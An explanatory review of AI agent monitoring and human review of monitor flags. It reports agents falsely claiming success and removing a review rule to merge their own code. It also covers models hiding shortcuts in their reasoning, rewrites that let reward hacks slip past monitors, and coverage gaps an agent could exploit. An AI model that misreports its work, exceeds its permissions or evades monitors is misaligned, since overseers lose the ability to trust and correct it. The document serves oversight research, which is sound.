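A monitor typically flagged a document if its *z*-score was more than 2 in the worrying direction. If the same fault affects every document, the average shifts too, and no document stands out. In small runs, *z* may also be unable to reach the threshold, because among *n* documents it can't exceed (*n* − 1)/√*n*, which is 2.85 for ten documents. One of the efficiency monitors had a threshold of 3, so it could never have flagged anything.

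Boston and colleagues then sorted the findings by severity, which left 243 for people to investigate, a 43-fold reduction. But 220 of those appeared only because the test setup counted hidden files created by Apple computers as missing documents. A company using this system would have had much less to review, but it would not have learned about the errors in its accounts.

This is an extreme case. The researchers knew about the faults in advance, and they used only rules and statistics, with no LLM judges. Separate software had confirmed that every inserted error was in place, so a tool that recalculated the totals could presumably have caught some of them. Boston and colleagues also expect a fault that affects only some documents to hide only some errors. A lack of alerts is reassuring only after any faults in how the system was assembled have been fixed.

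### False claims of success

An agent that fails but reports success can do more harm than one that reports its failure, because nobody knows to step in. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it.

The main data came from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Software compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so the true outcome is known. Agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 conversations. In 616 of the failures, the agent claimed to have done the job. Advani identified these cases by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "all set", and human labels matched the search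 results in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

Advani tested five language models as judges, each with five sets of instructions, and compared them with small detectors trained to recognize false success from the frequencies of words and word pairs. The best judge had an area under the ROC curve of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. A detector reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, and took about a millisecond per transcript, compared with four seconds for a judge.

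| Share of transcripts flagged | Detector: false successes found | Detector: precision | Best judge: false successes found | Best judge: precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

The detector does outperform the judge, but this comparison exaggerates its lead because the two were tested on sets with different shares of false successes. That share equals the fraction of transcripts flagged times the precision, divided by the detection rate. For the detector flagging 10% of transcripts, it is 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or 7%, which is close to the natural mix of false and true successes. For the judge, it is 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or 45%, because Advani ran the judges on a smaller, balanced set. Even a perfect judge that flags 10% of the transcripts in such a set can find only 22% of the false successes.

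If 7% of transcripts contain false successes, the judge's results imply that it would catch about 16% of them when it flags 10% of transcripts, and that about 11% of its flags would be correct. In 10,000 transcripts with 700 false successes, reviewers would read 1,000 flagged transcripts with either the detector or the judge. They would find about 500 false successes with the detector and about 110 with the judge, compared with 70 if the transcripts were flagged at random.

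The judges did badly because they treated confident language as evidence. Advani found that three of them rated failed tasks as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent claimed success than when it admitted defeat. Removing the closing message raised the best judge's area from 0.58 to 0.64. Giving that judge the full task specification, which the agent didn't have, brought no further improvement. The detector was less affected by confident language because it had been trained on examples with known outcomes, so it could pick up the wording that tends to accompany failure.

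The detector probably won't carry over to other tasks without new training. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or the reverse, the area under the curve fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, a simple version reached 0.79 to 0.83. The detector handled new models better than new subjects, with an average area of about 0.91 on model families left out of the training. Precision at the same threshold would also fall from 50% to about 12% if false successes made up 1% of traffic instead of 7%.

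The judges' poor results may not generalize either, because the five judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind today's best models and older than some of the agents they judged. Newer judges may do much better, although Advani found that reasoning models had no advantage.

Advani ran a second test on 1,879 runs by coding agents in AppWorld, a simulation of personal apps. The best judge had an area of 0.54 and the detector 0.95. This result deserves little weight because every run was a failure. The judges were asked whether the agent completed the task, so even a perfect judge would label every run a failure and get an area of about 0.5. The detector was predicting whether the agent had claimed success, which anyone can look up in the log.

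Checking the outcome directly is more reliable than using a detector or a judge. In the telecoms part of tau2-bench, where the simulated customer could verify the result, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% in the airline part and about 47% in the shop part. That is one setting with 15 cases, so the difference may have other causes. But tau2-bench itself used a database check to determine whether the agent had succeeded, and a company can often do the same or rerun an agent's tests. Detectors and judges are most useful where no such check exists.

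### Misbehaviour in real coding sessions

Transluce's judges read 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe weakening of review in 1.9% of the public ones and severe overselling in 1.8%.

In one of the severe cases, a project required a reviewer's approval before anyone could add code to its main version. The agent removed the requirement, merged its own change and then put the requirement back. In another, an agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented 16 decisions and saved them as the user's choices.

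Transluce checked its judges in several steps:

1. Claude Fable drafted the criteria from a description and annotated examples, and the researchers rewrote them by hand where necessary.
2. The researchers ran the judges on 100 random sessions, read cases marked severe, compared the results with a small hand-labelled set and revised the criteria.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as a sceptic. For each severe case, it made the strongest argument that nothing was wrong and then decided whether the verdict should stand.
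4. The researchers read the cases where the two models disagreed and revised the criteria again.

The final judge, Claude Opus 5, had to list the agent's claims, search the log for evidence of each one and quote it. This is more demanding than asking whether a task is complete, though Advani's judges gained little from checklists. Using a sceptic from a different company was also sensible, because it is less likely to share the judge's mistakes.

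These checks mainly remove false alarms, as Transluce intended. They don't measure what share of severe cases the judge caught, because the sceptic read only the cases that the judge had already marked severe. The criteria also told the judge to treat anything uncertain as not severe. The researchers found omissions particularly hard to catch, such as when an agent calls a change ready without running a required review, because the judge has to check the whole transcript for something that isn't there. The true rates in these sessions are therefore probably higher than 1.9% and 1.8%.

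These sessions may not be typical, however. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review, perhaps because that user's projects had unusually explicit rules to break. Without that user's cases, the rate would be about 1%. But many sessions had no review process to weaken, so the rate among sessions that had one must be higher.

In a far larger analysis, covering a million coding-agent tasks, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that most flagged events resulted from misunderstandings or overeagerness, with no adversarial intent. This fits the Transluce cases, where agents often called skipping a check "pragmatic". But the finding covers only flagged events. An agent that set out to deceive would try to avoid being flagged, so the finding can't show how rare deliberate deception is.

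### Known ways of cheating

Models in training sometimes find ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In April, Anthropic used a set of realistic reward hacks to test a key component of the system that monitors its training. The component detected about 90% of them.

A hack counted as detected if the monitor flagged it often enough for Anthropic to have rated it a severe issue in a real training run, so the 90% figure is not the share of cheating transcripts that the monitor flags. Training repeats similar tasks many times, which gives the monitor many chances to catch a hack. If it flagged only 30% of the instances of some hack, it would still almost certainly flag several in every hundred. If an agent in real use leaks a password once, the monitor has only one chance to flag it.

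The test also used only hacks that Anthropic already knew about, so it says little about unfamiliar ones. The monitor missed or didn't reliably catch:

- an attempt to use a tool in an unsupported way, which it took for mere inefficiency;
- some cases where the model did only the part of the task that would be graded;
- a wrong answer stated so confidently that the model grading it accepted it;
- a hack that the model's instructions had described as permissible.

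Anthropic then took transcripts of hacks that the monitor caught reliably and had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but none fell below the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically harsh, because it doesn't train its models against this monitor and they never get such feedback. That is a fair point about training, but it applies less well to a blocking monitor, which has to tell the agent when it has refused an action. OpenAI's Auto-review also explains why. An agent that keeps trying after each refusal is somewhere between the two tests.

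### Written reasoning as evidence

Monitors often rely on what an agent writes while it works out what to do, and training can make this evidence misleading. In one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

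| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---:|
| Terms in the reasoning that relate to shortcuts | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that go with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model became much less open about its shortcuts and apparently took more of them. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number it took silently would have risen from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on open admissions would have shown a drop of about 10% in shortcuts when the total had risen by about a quarter.

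Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence for both the size of the effect and its cause still comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

Other companies have made the same mistake. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accidentally gave the software that scores the model's work access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic uses as one of its monitors. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning.

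A model's reasoning can look innocent even when nothing has taught the model to hide anything. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models that misrepresent their work often write nothing about planning to deceive. A typical line is "Let me summarize what I've done." In Advani's data, false successes made up 79% of the failures of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, the largest share of any agent. The model explained at length why an action should have worked, without checking whether it had. A monitor looking for an intention to deceive would have found none, possibly because there was none.

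Reading a model's reasoning may still be useful because long, complicated plans are hard to carry out without writing them down. Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model gives a full and accurate account of its reasoning. But it argues that Mythos Preview probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about topics it doesn't write about. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, so it wasn't relying on information hidden in the exact wording.

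SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, supports this argument for now. When Mythos Preview wrote long reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, which is low but higher than the roughly 0% for earlier models.

This protection could weaken quickly, and companies may not notice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its reasoning, but that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

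### Deliberate concealment

Attacks designed to get past a monitor are the hardest test. Anthropic has published results for two versions of the after-the-fact judge that reads both the prompt and the output. The early version answered immediately, and the later one reasons before answering.

| Test material | Caught by the early version | Caught by the later version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack strategies by a METR tester, moderate effort | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
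| The same tester's best strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
| Attacks generated by a model | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Attacks by people in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real sessions with reckless or insecure behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Artificial sessions with dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Internal test set, after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 81% | 87% |
| Internal test set, after 400,000 tokens of harmless text | 77% | 87% |

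Letting the judge reason improved most of the results and made the judge less sensitive to large amounts of harmless text before the problem. The judge did best on artificial misbehaviour and somewhat worse on real sessions, where it detected 5 out of 7 problems. Seven sessions are too few to say how much worse, because this result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 29% to 96%.

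The second row is the most worrying because a skilled person found a strategy that almost always worked, and the better judge didn't help at all. An agent would have to know the strategy to use it, and Anthropic keeps it unpublished. In the row below, the attacking models received varying amounts of information about the best strategy, and the judge still caught nearly all their attacks. But a future model might work out the strategy itself or find it in leaked documents.

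The judge that reads only the output was tested on easier material. It caught all three models trained to misbehave and 96% of the SHADE-Arena conversations chosen for their stealth, but only 72% of single artificial outputs. Some misses were less serious cases in which the model considered a harmful action but decided against it, though Anthropic would still like to catch these. The judge also flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic, which without later filters would give people 12,000 flags to review per million outputs.

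Monitoring can still catch concealed behaviour that testing before release has missed. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to add faults to code only after it had been used several times with the same memory file. Anthropic's pre-release audit missed the behaviour because it never created those conditions, but its monitoring detected the faults. Unlike testing, monitoring doesn't require anyone to predict what will trigger the behaviour, as long as the monitor reads the session where it happens.

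### Gaps in coverage

Gaps in coverage lower all these detection rates. If a monitor covers half of the traffic and catches 80% of the problems there, it catches 40% overall when problems are equally common in both halves. Such a monitor is still fairly good at finding recurring problems, but poor at finding serious one-off incidents. If a faulty tool causes trouble in 20 separate sessions, the chance of missing it every time is 0.6²⁰, or less than 1 in 25,000, whereas a single unauthorised deletion has a 60% chance of going unnoticed.

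Anthropic argues that the gaps in its coverage in effect lower the detection rate by a fixed amount, because Mythos Preview is unlikely to know about and exploit them. If that is right, the 40% figure in the example is correct. But an agent that knew which half was unmonitored could do all its damage there, and the detection rate would be zero. Random sampling avoids this problem. Agents have sometimes interfered with monitoring or its records, and Charnock and colleagues list evasion of monitoring among the recent failures of internal controls at AI companies.

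METR's tester found new gaps at Anthropic, but none was as severe as those the company already knew about. This is reassuring because Anthropic had already found its worst weaknesses, but troubling because it was still operating with them. A company might leave a gap open partly because closing it would give human reviewers more work. If a monitor covers half the traffic, extending it to the rest roughly doubles the number of flags, unless the company also improves the filters.

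### When a model monitors its own kind

AI companies often use their own models to monitor their own agents. A monitor might then deliberately overlook bad behaviour by a related model, or both models might make the same mistake.

Anthropic has looked for deliberate collusion and thinks it unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had scored, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that didn't depend on the scores. They found few important misses and no sign of tampering. They also set up scenarios in which a Claude model monitored another copy of itself and might have had a reason to let something pass. None of the monitors behaved in a concerning way. But the scenarios were few and probably unrealistic, and another Claude model did most of the grading, so the test partly relied on the same kind of model it was meant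 to evaluate.

Shared mistakes are a more immediate concern than collusion. Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated, which did not require collusion. Two models with similar training may accept the same excuse, and both may miss a problem that neither has learned to look for. Anthropic says that agents that rarely misbehave can supervise one another only if their failures are independent.

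Some evidence suggests that stronger and more varied monitors would catch more. A judge that reasoned first caught more of the METR tester's moderate attacks. Advani found that the small detector and the best judge each caught some false successes that the other missed. Combining their scores raised the area under the curve modestly, from 0.834 to 0.855, but the judge takes thousands of times longer to run than the detector.

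Using different monitors also creates review work, because each one adds its own false alarms. Suppose a million transcripts contain 100 real problems, and each of two monitors catches 80% of the problems and flags 1% of harmless transcripts. People spend five minutes reviewing each transcript that either monitor flags. The middle row below uses the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured between the errors of nine LLM judges.

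| Monitors | Problems caught | False alarms | Extra review time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 80 | 10,000 | |
| Two with partly shared errors | 90 | 16,000 | 500 hours |
| Two with independent errors | 96 | 19,900 | 830 hours |

The independent pair catches more problems, but each additional problem takes about 50 hours of review in both cases. A company can reduce this review time by filtering out most of the false alarms, as long as the filter doesn't also discard the problems that only the second monitor caught.

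## How well do people review what monitors send them?

A flag prevents harm only if the person who reads it recognises the problem and can act on it. No company has published how often the people who review its AI monitors' flags do so. The closest evidence comes from other people who check things for a living, such as radiologists, and from experiments on professionals working with AI agents. In both, skilled people often miss problems or adopt the machine's conclusion without noticing.

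### Attention, rare problems and lost skill

When people watch for rare events, their attention starts to slip within about half an hour. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. The result applies most directly to someone who watches an agent live and waits for it to do something wrong. A reviewer working through a queue has to decide on every case, which probably keeps them more alert.

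People also miss more problems when problems are rare, even if they aren't tired. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe showed this with breast X-rays in 2013. Over nine months, they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12%. The second session was obviously a test, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But people who review flags from a monitor with 1% precision are in much the same position as the screening staff, because they rarely find a real problem and stop expecting to.

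Skill fades when people stop using it. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial processes, argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to take over. Some of the best current evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

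Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 software developers. Developers with AI assistance scored lower on comprehension, except when they used it for explanations instead of having it do the work. The trial measured how people acquire a skill, not how they lose one. Acquiring skills may matter just as much for monitoring, since a new reviewer who reads only summaries may never learn what an ordinary transcript looks like.

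### A coin flip that experts followed

Even alert, well-trained people can rely too much on automated advice. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested this with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. They used Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory service had raised farm productivity at a fictional cooperative, then recommended extending or ending the service.

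To get there, they had to make four decisions with no single right answer. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news article, lists them:

- measure output per hectare, or per unit of operating cost;
- compare changes over time, or compare levels with statistical adjustments;
- estimate the effect on the farms that enrolled, or on all members;
- count every farm equally, or give the big ones more weight.

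KIberblick's German article *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coin flip set which option a participant's agent would favour in each decision, and a separate flip set which it would favour in the final recommendation. Hidden instructions gave the agent its side, but also told it to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to switch sides if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the participants was told about this or guessed it.

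On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that the comparison group was the participants whose agents favoured the opposite option. If 86% of people choose option A when the agent favours A, and 14% choose it when the agent favours B, the agent's preference has moved the result by 72 percentage points, which is the effect Herdağdelen and colleagues report. If the agent had no influence, the two shares would be equal, and people would choose the agent's option half the time.

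| Measure | Result |
|---|---:|
| Decisions that matched the agent's assigned option | 86% |
| Decisions on which the agent gave its view before the participant took a position | 77% |
| Decisions on which the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives | 39% |
| Switches to the agent's side when it disagreed with a participant's existing view | 60% |
| Participants who repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices | 77% |
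| Participants who mentioned the agent in any explanation | 15% |
| Participants who rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's | 52% |

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). However, the four earlier decisions strongly influenced that recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from only the options the agents had favoured on those four decisions, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation.

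Another 11 people did the task without AI, but they chose to, so they are not a randomised control group. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 55% of their analyses (about 6 of 11) had serious flaws, compared with 6% (about 3 of 50) of those done with the agent. They also took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 with the agent. People who choose to work without AI may differ in other ways, but these figures are a reason not to conclude that experts would do better without the agent.

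Both options were always defensible, so the 86% doesn't measure how often reviewers accept a monitor's mistakes. The agent also had instructions to take a side, the study used only one task, and the participants knew the method but not farming. Just under a third had at most two years of experience in data analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But agents that aren't told to take a side also favor some options. In a check with no assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, as KIberblick notes.

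The study is relevant to monitoring because many flags also call for judgement. For example, a reviewer cannot look up whether "clean up the PR" permits an agent to overwrite a project's history, and the monitor's verdict is the first opinion the reviewer sees. Experience may not help much, since IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence in the study.

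People also follow advice that is plainly bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, with one option designed to be the best. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, and 76% to 87% of participants still called them helpful. The participants were members of the public, not trained reviewers, and the advisers were trying to mislead them.

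Expertise may improve review if it leads people to slow down. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) report on 20 professionals who did the same data-science assessment with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the output, and finished less as a result. Managers who judge reviewers by the number of cases they finish would therefore underrate the careful ones.

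### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." In their account, the user of an agent has to pursue a goal while also checking each step, judging its risks and keeping track of a plan that changes faster than anyone can read. Because the agent keeps asking for permission, nearly always for something harmless, the user stops paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Meanwhile the agent does the work that would have maintained the user's skills, so the user becomes less able to judge the requests that matter.

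Review can get worse through a feedback loop if a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of good work and trains the next model on them. Tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, so training rewards confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim. These plans make users even less careful. No one has to intend this, because it follows from rewarding approval when the goal is well-checked work.

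This is a position paper, and the support for its steps varies a lot.

| Step in the argument | Main support | Does it come from studies of agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Users stop reading approval requests | A company post, a working paper, an anonymous website and a 2013 experiment on supervising unmanned vehicles | Partly, and mostly as reports of the problem |
| Developers take shortcuts when they check agents | A 2026 study of developers who use coding agents | Yes |
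| People accept advice they see before forming a view | Experiments with simpler decision aids | No |
| Skills fade with use of AI | Colonoscopy, essay writing and older work on automation | No |
| Training on approvals makes agents harder to oversee | A proposed mechanism | No |

The developers in the second row treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is direct evidence, although Passi also co-wrote that study. Anthropic's experiment with hired testers is stronger evidence on approval fatigue than anything Mitchell and colleagues cite, because the testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. But the high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, since the testers may have been careless from the start. To show fatigue, researchers would need to find that the same people caught more at the beginning of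 a session than at the end.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that authorising an agent's actions, often in the middle of a long plan, is different from evaluating search results, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. The reply is reasonable, but people have already adapted in another way, by switching off the authorisation requests or handing them to a second model.

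The argument also applies less well to staff who review a monitor's flags, because they didn't ask for the agent's work and gain nothing by approving it. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend separating these roles. These reviewers are still at serious risk of losing skill and being swayed by the monitor's verdict.

### Reading a summary instead of the transcript

The most obvious drawback of reviewing an AI-written summary is that the reviewer doesn't see what it leaves out. For the coding agent that marked a login test as "skip" and then announced that everything passed, a summary might read "adjusted the test configuration, after which all tests passed". Each part of that is roughly true, and a reviewer would have no reason to suspect that the login test was skipped.

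A reviewer who sees only a summary also loses the means to disagree with it. A transcript shows what the user asked for and what the agent did, so two people can read it and reach different conclusions about whether the user consented. The summary "deleted old files at the user's request" already contains the conclusion that the user consented. Mitchell and colleagues point out that explanations can be wrong and can anchor people's judgement, and a summary is a kind of explanation.

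Companies still need summaries because transcripts take so long to read, but reviewers could read both the summary and the full transcript for some cases. With 50 cases a week, reading the transcripts for a random five would take between 50 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes at the reading speeds given earlier, and would show how often the summaries left out something important. The reviewer should write down a verdict from the summary first, because otherwise it's hard to tell whether the transcript changed it.

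### The missing tests of reviewers

Companies have started to let outsiders test their monitors. Apollo Research has inserted misbehaviour into real transcripts to see what Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review miss. But Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, found that no company has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what monitors flag. Anthropic's August risk report says the company "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

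Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers doesn't fill this gap because it measured how people respond to permission requests during a coding session. A safety reviewer has more time, knows that something looked suspicious and has no task of their own to finish, all of which should make them better at spotting problems. How much better is unknown, and Anthropic's staff wrongly dismissed some correct flags about faulty training environments.

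A test would be fairly easy to design. A company could randomly assign flagged transcripts, some with known problems, to reviewers who see only the summary, only the full transcript, or both with the monitor's verdict hidden. It would record which problems the reviewers found and how long they took. The results might embarrass the company, but they would show whether to spend money on better monitors, better summaries or more reviewers.

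### Fewer and better flags

The main argument for heavy filtering is that people may review a short list better than a long one. In the earlier worked example, the monitor alone sends people 10,089 cases, of which 90 (0.9%) are real problems. A second filter cuts this to 281 cases, of which 81 (29%) are real. If reviewers performed like the radiologists did when cancer was rare and when it was common, they would miss roughly 30% of the real problems in the long list and 12% in the short one.

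| Reviewers' miss rate | Problems found, long list | Problems found, short list |
|---|---:|---:|
| 12% on both lists | 79 | 71 |
| 30% on the long list, 12% on the short one | 63 | 71 |

If rarity affects reviewers as it affected radiologists, reviewers find more problems in total with the filter, even though it discards nine of them, and they save more than 800 hours a week. On these assumptions, the filter could discard up to about 20% of the real problems before reviewers found fewer than with the long list (0.70 / 0.88 = 0.80). The argument fails if the filter discards more than that, and Anthropic's filter seems to discard many real problems. The gain could also be much smaller because reading transcripts differs from reading X-rays, and because only 29% of the filtered transcripts contain real problems, whereas half the cases in the radiologists' second session had cancer.

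Some support comes from a study of medical software that shows doctors reminders. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a visit, and also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. Visits with many reminders may involve sicker patients and busier doctors, so the number of reminders may not fully explain the drop. The finding on repeats is still a good reason to group flags that share a cause.

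Mitchell and colleagues suggest reducing the number of decisions as well as flags. Software can check anything that needs no judgement, an agent can work freely within fixed limits, and a person can review related actions as a block once they are finished. Reviewing in blocks makes it easier to see how actions fit together, but it works only for actions that people can still undo.

### Planted cases and practice

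Planting known problems among reviewers' cases, as airports do with screeners, would measure how many they catch. It might also improve their performance, because they would find problems more often. If one of 50 weekly cases is a real problem, adding five planted ones raises the share of problems from 2% to 11% (6 of 55). Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. Their volunteers searched images, and no one has published an equivalent study with transcripts.

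Mitchell and colleagues would treat a missed planted case as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining, but one miss is too little evidence for that. A reviewer who catches 90% of planted cases and gets five a week will miss at least one in 41% of weeks (1 − 0.9⁵). Even if a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted cases, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Pooling the results for a whole team makes more sense.

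They also propose tracking whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same. This could equally mean that people have stopped checking or that they have become quicker with practice, and planted cases can help tell the two apart. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed may simply leave cases open for longer.

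Regularly reading unflagged transcripts is a remedy for fading skill. It's a poor way to find rare problems, but it shows reviewers what normal work looks like and lets them practice reading without a flag to guide them. The evidence that it preserves skill is indirect. Doctors' skills seem to decline when they rely on AI, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without it, but they cite no trial showing that this preserves people's ability to oversee agents. Reviewers should probably read unflagged transcripts in a separate session, because mixing 50 of them into a queue of 50 flagged ones would halve the share of real problems and could make reviewers miss more of them.

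### Judging before seeing the verdict

Reviewers could record their own opinion before they see the monitor's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people who used an AI decision aid. As a group, the designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing its recommendation and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chose its review software by user satisfaction would probably choose a less effective design.

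In the Anthropic study, participants who already had a view still switched to the agent's side 60% of the time when it disagreed. That is lower than the overall 86%, but the difference may be because the participants who spoke up first were more confident to begin with.

A monitoring queue poses an extra difficulty because reviewers know the monitor flagged every transcript in it, even if they can't see its severity scores. Their judgments would be truly independent only if the queue also contained harmless, unflagged transcripts, but adding these would make real problems rarer, with the drawback just described. An alternative with a smaller drawback follows from Herdağdelen and colleagues' suggestion that agents make the best case for each option. The monitor could present the strongest argument that a transcript is harmless and the strongest argument that it isn't, with the steps that support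 each. This should counter one-sided advice, though nobody has tested it on flags.

### Authority to stop the agent

A reviewer who spots a problem also needs the power to act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the agent carries on, from an effective gate, where a rejection prevents the next step. If reviewers recognise 90% of the problems they receive but can stop the agent in time in only half of those cases, they prevent 45% of the problems. Training them to recognise every problem would raise that to 50%, while giving them a reliable way to stop the agent in time could raise it to 90%.

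The evidence for this remedy comes mostly from reasoning and past incidents, not experiments. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an agent after a person started looking. A company can test whether its own reviewers would be faster by running an unannounced drill and timing how long a reviewer takes to stop a harmless agent.

Reviewers who have the formal authority to intervene may not use it if they expect to be criticized for doing so. A reviewer who halts an expensive training run over a false alarm will face complaints, while one who lets a doubtful case pass usually won't. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend removing output targets for reviewers and rewarding careful checking. Pistillo and colleagues propose a direct test of review for major decisions, such as whether to release a model. A company would have agents submit deliberately flawed proposals and count how many the responsible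 people overruled. If these people approved nearly all of them, the company would know that the agents were effectively making the decisions.
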